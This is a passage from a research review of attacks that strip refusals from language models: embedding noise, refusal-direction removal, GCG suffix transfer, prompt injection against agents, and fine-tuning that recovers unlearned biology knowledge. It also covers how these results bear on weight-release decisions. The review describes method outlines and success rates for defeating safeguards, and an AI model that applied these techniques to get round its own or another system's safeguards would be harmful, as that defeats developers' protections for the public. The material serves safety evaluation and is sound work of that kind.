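| Text suffix | 44% | 78% | 65% | 77% | 92% | 95% | 75.2% |
| Embedding suffix | 58% | 95% | 75% | 88% | 100% | 70% | 81.0% |
| Blended activations | 9% | 59% | 49% | 68% | 96% | 85% | 61.0% |
| Pruned neurons | 87% | 96% | 92% | 93% | 85% | 95% | 91.3% |
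| Refusal direction removed | 92% | 94% | 96% | 93% | 98% | 89% | 93.7% |
| Random noise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An earlier experiment by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Poisoning*, suggests why random noise can work. They gradually shifted one entry of the embedding vectors for ten harmful requests to Llama-2-7B. The model still refused after small shifts and produced off-topic or unreadable text after large ones. After intermediate shifts, it sometimes still understood the request but no longer refused it. The researchers suggest that the meaning of a request and the signal that triggers refusal are in partly separate parts of the vector. Dubey and colleagues found a similar pattern, with success rising to a peak and then falling as they increased the noise. They chose the noise level separately for each model, using a small sample of harmful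 requests.

The clearest evidence that the noise matters comes from Llama-3.1-8B. Making each request directly up to 20 times succeeded on 8% of requests. With noise, every request succeeded within 16 tries, after an average of 1.8. Repetition can't explain the gap, because the noise attack stayed within the same 20-try limit and was tested on the same model and requests, with the same judge.

The noise attack's lead over the other attacks is less certain. Its 20 runs test 20 different changes, while each of the other methods makes one fixed change per request and uses its 20 runs only to sample different replies. If all requests to Llama-3.1-8B were equally difficult, an average of 1.8 tries would mean that a single draw of noise works about 56% of the time, well below the 92% for removing the refusal direction. Some requests are probably much easier than others, which would raise the single-draw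 figure, but the 100% is still partly due to repeated draws.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, noise had succeeded on 93% of requests after 20 runs, behind three other attacks at 94% to 96%. Dubey and colleagues then kept drawing noise for the remaining seven requests, up to 160 times, and reported 100% in the table. A fairer test would also have let the other methods vary their changes, for instance by starting the embedding search from several different points.

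Mistral-7B and SmolLM3-3B distort the averages because they answered nearly every direct request. On Mistral-7B, all five of the older attacks did worse than direct requests. The embedding suffix succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 99% for direct requests. An attacker with embedding access can always send the request with its embeddings unchanged, so the lower rate reflects a poor attack rather than a safer model.

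On the three models that usually refused, direct requests averaged 12%, the text suffix 62% and the embedding suffix 76%. Finding either suffix requires gradients, so the 14-point gap between them is the table's closest measure of what writing vectors adds to writing text. Blending activations averaged 39%, even though it requires deeper access to the model than a text suffix does, and on Llama-3.1-8B it barely improved on direct requests. These results depend at least as much on how good each attack is as on how much access it needs.

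Dubey and colleagues also defined success generously, counting partial answers and loops of repeated harmful text as unsafe. They list eight examples of requests that only noise got a particular model to answer. Seven ask for medical treatment plans or investment advice and one for a pornographic story, though the paper also names a few more serious cases. All six models are small, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and the study doesn't show whether noise works as well on much larger ones.

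### The refusal direction

Several of the attacks in the table build on Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They averaged a model's activations over harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a vector, and its direction turned out to control refusal in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. If $\hat{r}$ is that direction, scaled to length one, an attacker can replace an activation $h$ with

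$$h' = h - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}h$$

This removes the part of $h$ that lies along the refusal direction. The models then answered many harmful requests they would have refused. Adding the refusal direction to the activations made models refuse harmless requests, and one refused to list the health benefits of yoga. An equivalent edit to the weights makes the removal permanent, which is how people produce abliterated models. The method requires no examples of harmful answers.

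With Llama-2-7B's default system prompt, removing the direction succeeded on 22.6% of requests, compared with 34.5% for GCG. Without the prompt, removing the direction succeeded on 79.9%. Arditi and colleagues point out that anyone with the weights can leave out the system prompt, so the 79.9% figure describes this attacker better. It isn't comparable with GCG's 34.5%, though, because GCG was tested with the prompt.

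*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, rather than a single direction for all of them. Removing one left other components of refusal in place. However, the directions all had much the same effect on how often the model refused when the researchers added or subtracted them.

If newer models spread refusal more widely, removing it should be getting harder. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested this on five pairs of older and newer models with 972 harmful prompts. After direction-based removal, the newer model in a pair refused between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more than the older one. With a method that optimises the weight edit instead of removing a direction, the range was 26 points less to 34 points more. Every model got the same limited search, so these results show how much refusal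 survives a fixed effort, and a more persistent attacker might remove the rest.

Young also reviews defences. In one study, training against removal of the refusal direction cut its success on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%. But when an attacker could try 96 variants of the edit on Llama-3.1-8B and keep the best, defences designed to resist fine-tuning still allowed 79% to 98% success, compared with 99% for the undefended model.

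Effort had just as large an effect on Llama 4 Scout. In work from March 2026, Jenny and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one that differed by a few words. They then overwrote part of the model's internal state for the harmful request with its state for the harmless one, rather than removing a direction. This produced actionable answers to 32.8% of requests overall, compared with 7.1% for asking directly. For requests about cyberattacks and bypassing security, the rate was 39.8%, and it rose to 69.1% when the researchers tried up to three harmless versions of each request.

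The extra 29 points came from more work with the same access. More work could also explain some of the gap between 7.1% and 32.8%, because each twin came with 32 different settings while the direct request got a single reply.

### Are the answers any use?

An intervention strong enough to stop a refusal can also damage the answer. Jenny and colleagues saw this in their attack. The model refused when they overwrote too little of its internal state, and answered the harmless twin prompt instead when they overwrote too much. They add that trying more twins raises the success rate without necessarily making the answers more useful.

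Schwinn and colleagues checked the quality of the replies produced under attack using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Perplexity fell under attack, which they took as a sign that the text was still fluent. But repetitive text can also have low perplexity, and they did not check whether the answers were correct.

Removing the refusal direction is gentler, and Arditi and colleagues describe its effect on other abilities as minimal. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) suggests that maths may be more exposed than other abilities, because a small disturbance early in a chain of reasoning can spoil the final answer. Removing the direction can also change a model's confidence. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared original and abliterated versions of two models on decisions that the originals never refused to make. The edited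 Gemma 4 became less confident and the edited Qwen3 more confident, and a loss of ability to follow instructions didn't explain the changes.

A model that stops refusing also doesn't gain any skill. In one security test that Young cites, removing a single direction raised the rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but the task score rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. Another study found that abliterated coding models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into software but often couldn't do it, and that model size limited their success. So an attack success rate near 100% on a small model mostly measures willingness. The same rate would be much more worrying on a model that could do the harmful task.

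### Would a real attacker bother?

Anyone who has downloaded a model can run these attacks. Dubey and colleagues found that the noise attack usually produced its first harmful reply within a minute on a single data-centre GPU. Removing the refusal direction takes more preparation, but for many models users can download an "abliterated" copy, from which someone else has already removed it.

Yuan and colleagues describe a less obvious attack, in which someone could package a model with hidden code that alters the embeddings when certain harmful requests arrive, then share it as a normal download. The weights would be unchanged, so checking them alone would find nothing. Their attack had an average success rate of 96.43% across six models. People who want harmful answers seem to have little need for the disguise, since they can look for an uncensored model openly. The attack matters more for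 a company that installs the package in good faith and offers it to its own users.

The main objection is that a person with the weights can get the same result in other ways. Prefill worked on nearly every model that Struppek and colleagues tested, and it takes less expertise than editing activations. Fine-tuning is another option. Jenny and colleagues exclude it by assuming an attacker with little data or computing power, but Qi and colleagues needed little of either for the six training steps they used on Llama-2-7B.

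Schwinn and colleagues compared embedding attacks with fine-tuning on requests that neither method had trained on. Fine-tuning succeeded on 88.8% of them after 50 steps. An embedding attack with one reusable set of vectors reached the same rate after nine steps and 91.6% after 20, using less memory and no harmful training examples. The embedding attack was more efficient, but its lead of about three points is small, and longer fine-tuning might have closed it.

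For an ordinary open-weight model, embedding and activation attacks probably don't change what a determined person can get, but they make it quicker. The case for testing them is stronger when a developer says that a defence will hold after release. The circuit-breaker results show that a defence can stop every text attack in a test and still fail against someone who sets embeddings or activations directly. These attacks hardly matter on hosted models at present, since none of the leading providers' standard products lets customers do this.

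Embedding attacks can also test whether a model still has knowledge that its developer tried to remove. Schwinn and colleagues tried this on a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The original model answered 34.5% of 55 questions about the books correctly, and the altered one 3.6%. With an embedding attack, the altered model answered 30.9% correctly in at least one of its tries, so most of the knowledge was still there. But when they sampled 100 replies to each question at a high temperature, without changing the embeddings, at least one reply was correct for 27.8% of the questions. Someone who could only set the temperature and sample repeatedly could therefore recover most of what the attack did.

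## Do results from one kind of access carry over to another?

In the Harry Potter test, repeated sampling did nearly as well as an embedding attack. If results usually carried over like that, a developer could test a model under one kind of access and infer how vulnerable it is under the others.

"Carry over" could mean that an attack found with more access also works for someone with less, or that a model's score under one kind of access predicts its score under another, where the attacker may use a completely different method. One can be true without the other. For example, a string of text tuned on one model may not work on a second model that is just as easy to jailbreak in other ways.

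### An attacker can type text but not vectors

GCG needs a model's weights to run, but it produces text that anyone can paste into a chat box. An embedding attack produces vectors, which can't be entered in a chat service because users send text and the provider looks up the embeddings. Rounding the vectors to the nearest tokens turns them into text, but this can undo the attack.

Even if a second model did accept vectors, the attack would probably fail there. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove this for a simple case. Take a model whose output is

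$$f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$$

where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation of the input, a list of $H$ numbers, and $w$ turns that list into an output. A second model can hold the same information in rotated form and rotate $w$ to match, so that both models give the same output for every input. Any text that fools one then fools the other. But if an attacker adds a vector $\delta$ to the representation, the output changes by $w\cdot\delta$ in the first model and by $w\cdot Q\delta$ in the second, where $Q$ is the rotation. For a random rotation and the vector that does most damage to the first model, the effect on the second is on average only about

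$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

times as large. With 4,096 numbers that is about 1.2%, and it is as likely to push the output the wrong way as the right way.

Real models never behave identically, so the proof doesn't guarantee that text will transfer. In one of Gupta and colleagues' experiments, a single piece of adversarial text succeeded from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on the new model. Their tests on vectors fit the theory better. They optimised 80 free vectors on one language model and inserted them into others that use vectors of the same length. The vectors mostly failed to make the other models more harmful, except where the models' representations were already closely aligned. *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that attacks on one open model's activations can sometimes work on another, and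 such alignment may be the reason.

### GCG and the older hosted models

Andy Zou and colleagues introduced GCG in 2023. To find a suffix, it minimises the same kind of loss $\mathcal{L}$ as Schwinn and colleagues' embedding attack, but it can use only real tokens. To choose a replacement for the token at position $j$, GCG estimates how much each candidate $v$ would change the loss:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \nabla_{e_j}\mathcal{L}\cdot(e_v - e_j)$$

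Here $e_j$ is the current token's embedding and $e_v$ is the candidate's. GCG then tests candidates with the largest predicted fall in loss and keeps the best. By adding up the loss over many requests and several models, an attacker can search for one suffix that works on all of them. Zou and colleagues found suffixes on open models such as Vicuna that also jailbroke hosted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Keeping a model's weights private therefore didn't fully protect it from gradient attacks, since an attacker could use another model's weights.

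Later work found this kind of transfer unreliable and tried to improve it. In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to GCG's target, which is an opening in exact words, even when the model would naturally comply in different ones. Much of the search therefore goes into forcing a phrasing that suits only the model it runs on. They put the desired opening into the prompt as guidance and scored only its first few tokens. Prompts found on Llama-3-8B then succeeded 50.3% of the time on average across seven other models, up from 18.4%. The rate was 88.2% on Vicuna-7B and 10.7% on Gemma-7B. People also tell models how to begin in handwritten jailbreaks, so some of the gain may have little to do with gradients.

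*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty for the refusals that often follow an agreeable opening. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) replaced gradients with random changes guided by logits, which made it possible to search on several models with different tokenisers at once. *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) trained a small generator on 1,686 suffixes that GCG had found on three open models, then sampled new suffixes from it.

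| Study | Models used for the search | Suffixes or prompts per request | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Other hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, standard target | Llama-3-8B | One | 46.8% | 5.8% | |
| Yang and colleagues, guided target | Llama-3-8B | One | 72.2% | 13.5% | |
| Xu, Li and colleagues, plain GCG | Vicuna-7B | One | 30% | 0% | Gemini 1.5: 4%; Gemini 2: 0% |
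| Xu, Li and colleagues, TAO-Attack | Vicuna-7B | One | 82% | 8% | Gemini 1.5: 6%; Gemini 2: 4% |
| Nurlanov and colleagues | Several open models | Up to 20 | 82.9% | 22.0% | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 51.2% |
| Rajput and Subramanyam | Three open models | Many | 99% | | GPT-4o: 45% |

High success rates on GPT-3.5 Turbo probably reflect that model's weak refusals more than how well attacks transfer in general. Vicuna's training on shared ChatGPT conversations could explain why attacks found on Vicuna work well against GPT-3.5 Turbo, but attacks found on Llama models do well against it too. The one-suffix attacks did far worse on the newer models. Rajput and Subramanyam's 45% on GPT-4o isn't comparable with TAO-Attack's 8% on GPT-4 Turbo, because they counted a request as a success if any of many suffixes worked.

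Nurlanov and colleagues also found that attacks transfer better when the search uses a greater variety of models. Adding Llama 3 raised success on GPT-4 Turbo from 12.2% to 22.0%. Suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better than those of 40 to 60, although the longer ones worked better on the model used to find them. So a tester who keeps only the attack that works best on the open model may discard the ones most likely to work on other models.

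The attacker may not need gradients on the open model. With equal computation and one prompt per request, the basic version of Nurlanov and colleagues' search succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama 2, and GCG, which uses gradients, succeeded on 45%. The difference is within the margin of error.

### Tests on newer hosted models

*JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) optimised attacks in the embedding space of Qwen2.5-14B, converted them into text and sent the text to hosted models. The attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9% on GPT-5.1 and 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro. These models are about a year old, but the rates are well above those of GCG suffixes on GPT-4 Turbo.

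The embedding search may not account for most of the attacks' success. Each attack started as a readable jailbreak prompt written by a model that Wu and colleagues had fine-tuned to write such prompts. Before any optimisation, these starting prompts succeeded on 18.3% of the study's own test cases on Qwen2.5-14B, according to one judge. Measuring what the search added on Claude or Gemini would require the starting prompts' scores on those models too.

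Strings that make no sense to a human reader seem to transfer much less well. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. The researchers used GCG on Qwen3-4B and kept only cases where the resulting string worked on that model. The same strings succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen3 models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Software checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's action, such as sending an email, so no judge was involved.

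GPT-5 was more vulnerable to direct attack than the transfer result alone might suggest. Hofer and colleagues also ran TAP, the tree search over prompts, directly against GPT-5 with only chat-style access. About 5% of TAP's attempts worked, but across four separate searches, one version of the attack succeeded at least once on 30% of the combinations of user task and attacker goal. Prompt injection isn't a refusal jailbreak, and the two rates may differ for other models. Still, a failed transfer attack is poor evidence of robustness if nobody has also attacked the target directly.

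FAR.AI's leaderboard is also a rough test of transfer, because every model received the same readable jailbreaks. Those that were universal on Grok 4.5 weren't universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues mostly adapted public prompts instead of copying them, because providers patch exact wordings that circulate widely. They think the method behind a prompt transfers, rather than its exact wording.

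### Predicting which jailbreaks transfer

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) report in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer if it works reliably on the first model and if the two models represent text in similar ways. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten replies to each prompt from each of 20 open-weight models. They measured a jailbreak's strength on a model by the average harmfulness of the ten replies, and used the most harmful reply to decide whether it had succeeded.

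To compare two models, they fed both 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded, for each prompt, the 100 others whose representations were closest. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the sets of links between neighbours in models A and B, the similarity is

$$\frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

This works even if the models use vectors of different lengths, because it depends only on which prompts are neighbours.

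Across all 380 ordered pairs of models, an attack's strength on one model better predicted its success on the other when the two were more similar. None of the very similar pairs showed poor transfer, but attacks also transferred well between some dissimilar models, so low similarity does not guarantee safety. The relationship between similarity and transfer was more consistent among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

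Angell and colleagues then made models more similar on purpose. They trained one open model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in the first model's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. When a Qwen model imitated a Gemma model, for example, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then worked better on the model it had copied, and so did new GCG attacks built on the imitator.

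This is worrying for a company that offers only chat access. An attacker could ask its model thousands of harmless questions, train an open model on the answers, and search for jailbreaks on that copy with full access to gradients. The company would receive few harmful requests to detect until the attacker tried those jailbreaks on its model. Angell and colleagues conclude that training a model to refuse isn't enough and that developers need external classifiers. They tested only open-weight models, though, so the effect may be smaller against a hosted model with a hidden reasoning stage and filters.

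Small changes to a model can also make an attack fail. *Snare* (2026) reports much weaker transfer of suffixes between a base model and a version of it adapted with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. This seems at odds with the finding about similarity, since an adapted model should resemble its base. Perhaps GCG suffixes depend on details of the weights that readable jailbreaks don't. In any case, a company that fine-tunes an open model before hosting it can't assume that suffix results for the original apply to its own version.

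### Comparing scores across 65 versions of one model

Testing whether scores from one kind of access predict scores from another requires comparing many models. The best evidence comes from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used eight methods to suppress its knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon, a process known as unlearning. They took eight snapshots from each training run, which gave 64 versions, and added a publicly released model for a total of 65.

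They measured the knowledge with a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%, then tried to bring it back with eleven attacks. Five changed only the input text: GCG, two other automated searches, a version of PAIR and a handwritten prompt. They group the other six as tampering: changing embeddings, changing activations, pruning weights, fine-tuning on unrelated text, fine-tuning on biology papers with LoRA, and fine-tuning all the weights on biology papers. Each attack had to work for any question, so that it couldn't just force particular answers.

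These are the test scores for the original model and for the best version from four of the methods:

| Version | Before any attack | After the best text attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Random misdirection (RMU), which disturbs activations on harmful text | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM, which imitates a model without the knowledge | 24% | 38% | 71% |
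| Representation rerouting, also called circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR, which trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester with only text attacks would have judged representation rerouting nearly perfect, because the best text attack gained two points. But fine-tuning recovered most of the knowledge. Circuit breakers had failed in the same way against embedding attacks.

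Fine-tuning also restored the knowledge quickly. Che and colleagues describe their fine-tuning attacks as taking at most 16 steps, although their list of settings includes a few longer runs. One attack used a single step on 64 examples from biology papers chosen as harmless, and it raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR resisted best, with only one of nine fine-tuning attacks gaining more than ten points, but the TAR model could barely hold a conversation, scoring 0.12 on a test of written answers where the original model scored 0.78.

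Che and colleagues then ran a principal component analysis on the results of all eleven attacks against 65 models. This method finds a few underlying quantities that account for most of the differences in a table. Three components explained 89% of the variation in how much each attack recovered, so the eleven results provide much less information than eleven independent results would. The text attacks were especially alike, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97. The tampering attacks correlated less strongly with them and with each other.

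The most useful comparison for a developer is between the better of the two kinds of biology fine-tuning and the best of the five text attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. UK AISI then supplied a text attack that the researchers working on the defences hadn't seen, and fine-tuning still matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

Tampering results also helped predict how well the most successful text attack would do. With four attack results as predictors, the correlation between prediction and outcome was $r = 0.77$ when all four were text attacks and 0.83 when some were tampering attacks, so the predictions explained about 59% and 69% of the variation. Tampering results did not consistently improve predictions of how well text attacks would do on average.

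### How far the result extends

All 65 models descend from one 8-billion-parameter model, and 64 of them are snapshots from eight training runs. Snapshots from the same run resemble each other, so the evidence is closer to eight independent cases than to 65. Che and colleagues therefore warn against treating their significance figures as formal tests. Attack success on the multiple-choice test also only weakly predicted performance on UK AISI's own biology evaluation.

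The difference between unlearning and refusal is a bigger problem for this report's question. A model that refuses still has the knowledge, and a jailbreak only has to get the model to reveal it. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine versions of Llama-3-8B, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one uncensored version trained to comply with everything. Fine-tuning again beat the best of the five text attacks on every model except the uncensored one. But tampering scores and text scores had no clear correlation, and nine models are too few to settle whether one exists. Three components explained 96% of the variation this time, but that is less impressive with only nine models, which can produce at most eight components.

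They also tried Cascade, a commercial attack from Haize Labs that needs only chat access and works over several turns of conversation. Tampering scores correlated with Cascade's success on the nine models but generally didn't exceed it. So a tester who had fine-tuned these models and treated the result as the worst case could have underestimated how vulnerable they were.

Xu, Huang and colleagues' 2024 study is another reason to doubt that refusal scores under one kind of access predict those under another. They used the same measure of how a model internally represents harm to guide two attacks, one that changed activations and one that wrote prompts. On 50 requests to Llama-2-7B, GPT-4 judged the answers useful 92% of the time for the activation attack and 44% for the prompt attack. On Llama-2-13B the figures were 96% and 28%. The two models' activation scores differ by only 4 points, while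 their prompt scores differ by 16, though with 50 requests some of that 16-point difference could be chance.

### Which inferences are sound

If a jailbreak works through chat, an attacker with more access to the same model can achieve at least as much. This holds even if the chat service has filters, since the attack got past them and a downloaded copy has none. It does not hold if the jailbreak relied on the service's tools or on an unpublished version of the model. A low vulnerability score in chat tests does not limit what an attacker with more access could achieve. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro refused almost every direct request but complied when the attacker wrote the start of its response (a prefill).

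In the other direction, the true worst case with weight access is a ceiling on the worst case with chat access, by the inequality in the section on comparing success rates. A test only estimates that ceiling, and fine-tuning alone can fall short of it, as Cascade and the five exceptions to the UK AISI result show. The tester should therefore also run the best chat attacks and score each request by whichever attack did the most harm. If this combined test finds very little harm, there is good reason to expect little from chat users, but if it finds a lot, chat users may or may not be able to do the same. For example, reporting the tampering score for representation rerouting as the chat risk would have greatly overstated that risk.

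Neither bound gives a usable estimate of the rate at another level of access. Che and colleagues got their correlation of 0.83 by fitting a formula to dozens of variants of one model, all with known scores, and a developer with a new model has no such collection. Rankings may carry over better than rates. When Timm and colleagues compared random and expert-built jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini, the weakest combinations of model and subject were largely the same for both sets (a rank correlation of 0.93), even though the expert's set contained many times more universal jailbreaks. But both sets used the same access, so this is only weak evidence that rankings hold when access changes.

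Tests on one model support even narrower conclusions about a different model. If attack text that works on the first model also works on the second, that proves the second has at least that weakness, but a failure shows only that this particular text didn't work.

None of these inferences applies to the filters and account bans around a hosted model. A tamperer works directly on the weights, so the result would be the same whether the company's output filter stopped every harmful reply or none. A hosted model could score 100% for vulnerability under fine-tuning and still be hard to misuse through its API. Only an attack on the complete service can measure how hard it is to misuse.

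## What should decide whether a model's weights are released?

Publishing a model's weights lets people run it outside the developer's service, so a release decision has to depend on what people can do with the weights alone. A developer could use jailbreak success rate as a threshold, attacking its own model and publishing the weights only if, say, fewer than 10% of harmful requests succeeded.

If release required an attack success rate below some threshold, almost no model would pass when testers had the same access as someone who downloads the weights. Prefill, where the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer, was enough to bring success rates close to 100% on nearly all the open-weight models that Struppek and colleagues tested. Testing through chat would give lower rates, but it would then pass models like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused nearly every direct request until the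 attacker used prefill.

Success rates are also a poor way to rank models by the harm they could do. In tests by Dubey and colleagues, SmolLM3-3B gave harmful answers to 97% of direct requests. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, originally refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. A threshold based on direct requests would block the release of SmolLM3 and allow the release of GLM-5.3. Yet SmolLM3 has only 3 billion parameters, while GLM-5.3 can find unknown flaws in a web browser and combine them into a working attack.

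Models still differ in what they can do once they stop refusing, in how much effort or money it takes to make them stop, and in how much the resulting model adds to what anyone can already download. Deciding whether to release a model's weights requires evidence on all three.

### What does it cost to remove refusals?

Refusals might still deter people who would misuse a model on a whim but wouldn't go to any trouble. Whether they do depends on how much trouble it takes, and the most detailed public figures are for GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis published by Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post about the analysis, breaks that range down by technique:

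| Technique | Access it needs | How often GLM-5.3 complied | Preparation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model it is taking part in a security exercise | Chat | 64% | None |
| Writing the start of the model's reasoning | Prefill | 92% | None |
| Editing the weights to remove refusals (abliteration) | Weights | 100% | About $4,400 |

Anthropic's edit took about 2,200 hours of GPU time. In a footnote, the company estimates that an experienced team would need closer to 600 hours, or about $1,200, but nobody has reported doing it for that amount. After the edit, the model refused only 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests and did no worse on science questions.

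Even $4,400 overstates the obstacle, because only one person has to pay it. According to Vonk, modified copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days of the release, and anyone can download one for free. The other two techniques need no edit. If each attempt at the cover story has an independent 64% chance of working, at least one of three attempts will succeed about 95% of the time. Refusals would stop someone who asks once and gives up, but even a fairly casual attacker could tell the model a simple lie.

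Hardware is probably a bigger deterrent than refusals. GLM-5.3 is too large for a laptop, so a user has to rent data-centre machines or find a company that hosts it. But hosting can be cheap. Anthropic's researchers had a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turn a known Chrome bug into a working chain of exploits. The work took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of computing, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

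Getting past refusals can be cheap on closed models too. Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks for two hosted models at an average cost of less than $300 each. These costs aren't strictly comparable with the cost of editing weights, but they suggest that price alone doesn't separate open models from closed ones. The important difference is that a provider can respond afterwards by blocking the jailbreak and banning the accounts that use it, while Z.ai can do nothing about an edited copy on someone else's server.

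Fasano and colleagues add that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because Claude's API doesn't accept a prefill and nobody outside Anthropic has the weights, so an outsider could have tried only one of the three techniques on Claude, the cover story. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, as Vonk points out, and has a commercial interest in the conclusion that closed models are safer.

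### Testing a model without its refusals

A developer that expects people to remove a model's refusals can remove them first and measure what the model can do without them. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, and its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls the method malicious fine-tuning. Unlike abliteration, the method also tries to make the model better at the harmful task.

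For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained gpt-oss on them by reinforcement learning, giving it a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a system to retrieve hidden text. They then compared the results with those of other models.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, a model OpenAI hosted at the time and had already rated below "High" for both biology and cybersecurity on its Preparedness Framework's scale of dangerous capabilities. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these findings contributed to its decision to release the weights.

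This is much better evidence for a release decision than a jailbreak rate, because it estimates what a capable attacker would end up with. It is still a lower bound, like the result of any attack. Few attackers in 2025 could have trained gpt-oss better than OpenAI's own staff, but the weights will still be available when attackers have better methods and cheaper computing. A test for a permanent release has to leave some margin for those future attackers.

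Thinking Machines Lab, a US company, used a similar study for Inkling, an open-weight model it released in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes this fine-tuning study, which was meant to bring out the model's worst-case abilities, along with internal tests and early access for four outside organisations. FAR.AI tested whether Inkling helps with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, and Scale AI looked for general misuse. Handshake AI tested how the model treats vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide or self-harm.

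In that last area, trained behaviour still matters in an open model, because someone in a crisis isn't trying to edit the weights and will get the model's ordinary responses. The fine-tuning study is more relevant to weapons and hacking.

The company concluded that Inkling probably wouldn't add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It did not think comparing abilities was enough, so it also considered whether Inkling's ability to accept images and audio, and people's ability to customise it, would make an existing dangerous ability easier to use. A model that isn't the best at anything can still add risk if it is cheaper or simpler to run than better models.

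### How outsiders judged Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Governments have begun to run their own tests before weights are released. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) is a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability by the British institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It was published on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's promised deadline for releasing the weights.

ExploitBench tests how well a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The most cyber-capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

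The assessors also had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. This shows that it can succeed, but the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

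The assessment doesn't report a jailbreak rate. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these attacks, and the assessors switched off the US models' system-level safeguards so that they could compare the models' abilities. This is a sound way to compare them, but unlike OpenAI's test, the assessment describes no fine-tuning to improve the model, so someone with K3's weights might get more out of it than the assessors did. They also had to estimate K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. They make no recommendation about whether Moonshot should publish the weights.

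GLM-5.3 arrived three weeks later and was much stronger. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had specifically trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai says it then held back the weights for two weeks to finish safety testing and hardening. The hardening either didn't address the three techniques in Anthropic's test or didn't work against them.

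The apparent gap in ability between GLM-5.3 and the best closed models can change with the counting method, just as a jailbreak rate changes with the judge. On ExploitBench, Anthropic counted complete exploits and got 50 in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, the model it had restricted to selected organisations in April. That difference is small enough to be chance. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial progress. By that method, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% and the best US model scored 100%. Z.ai reported 54.4% for its model and 78.0% for Anthropic's later Mythos 5, according to the journalists Baptista and Chen.

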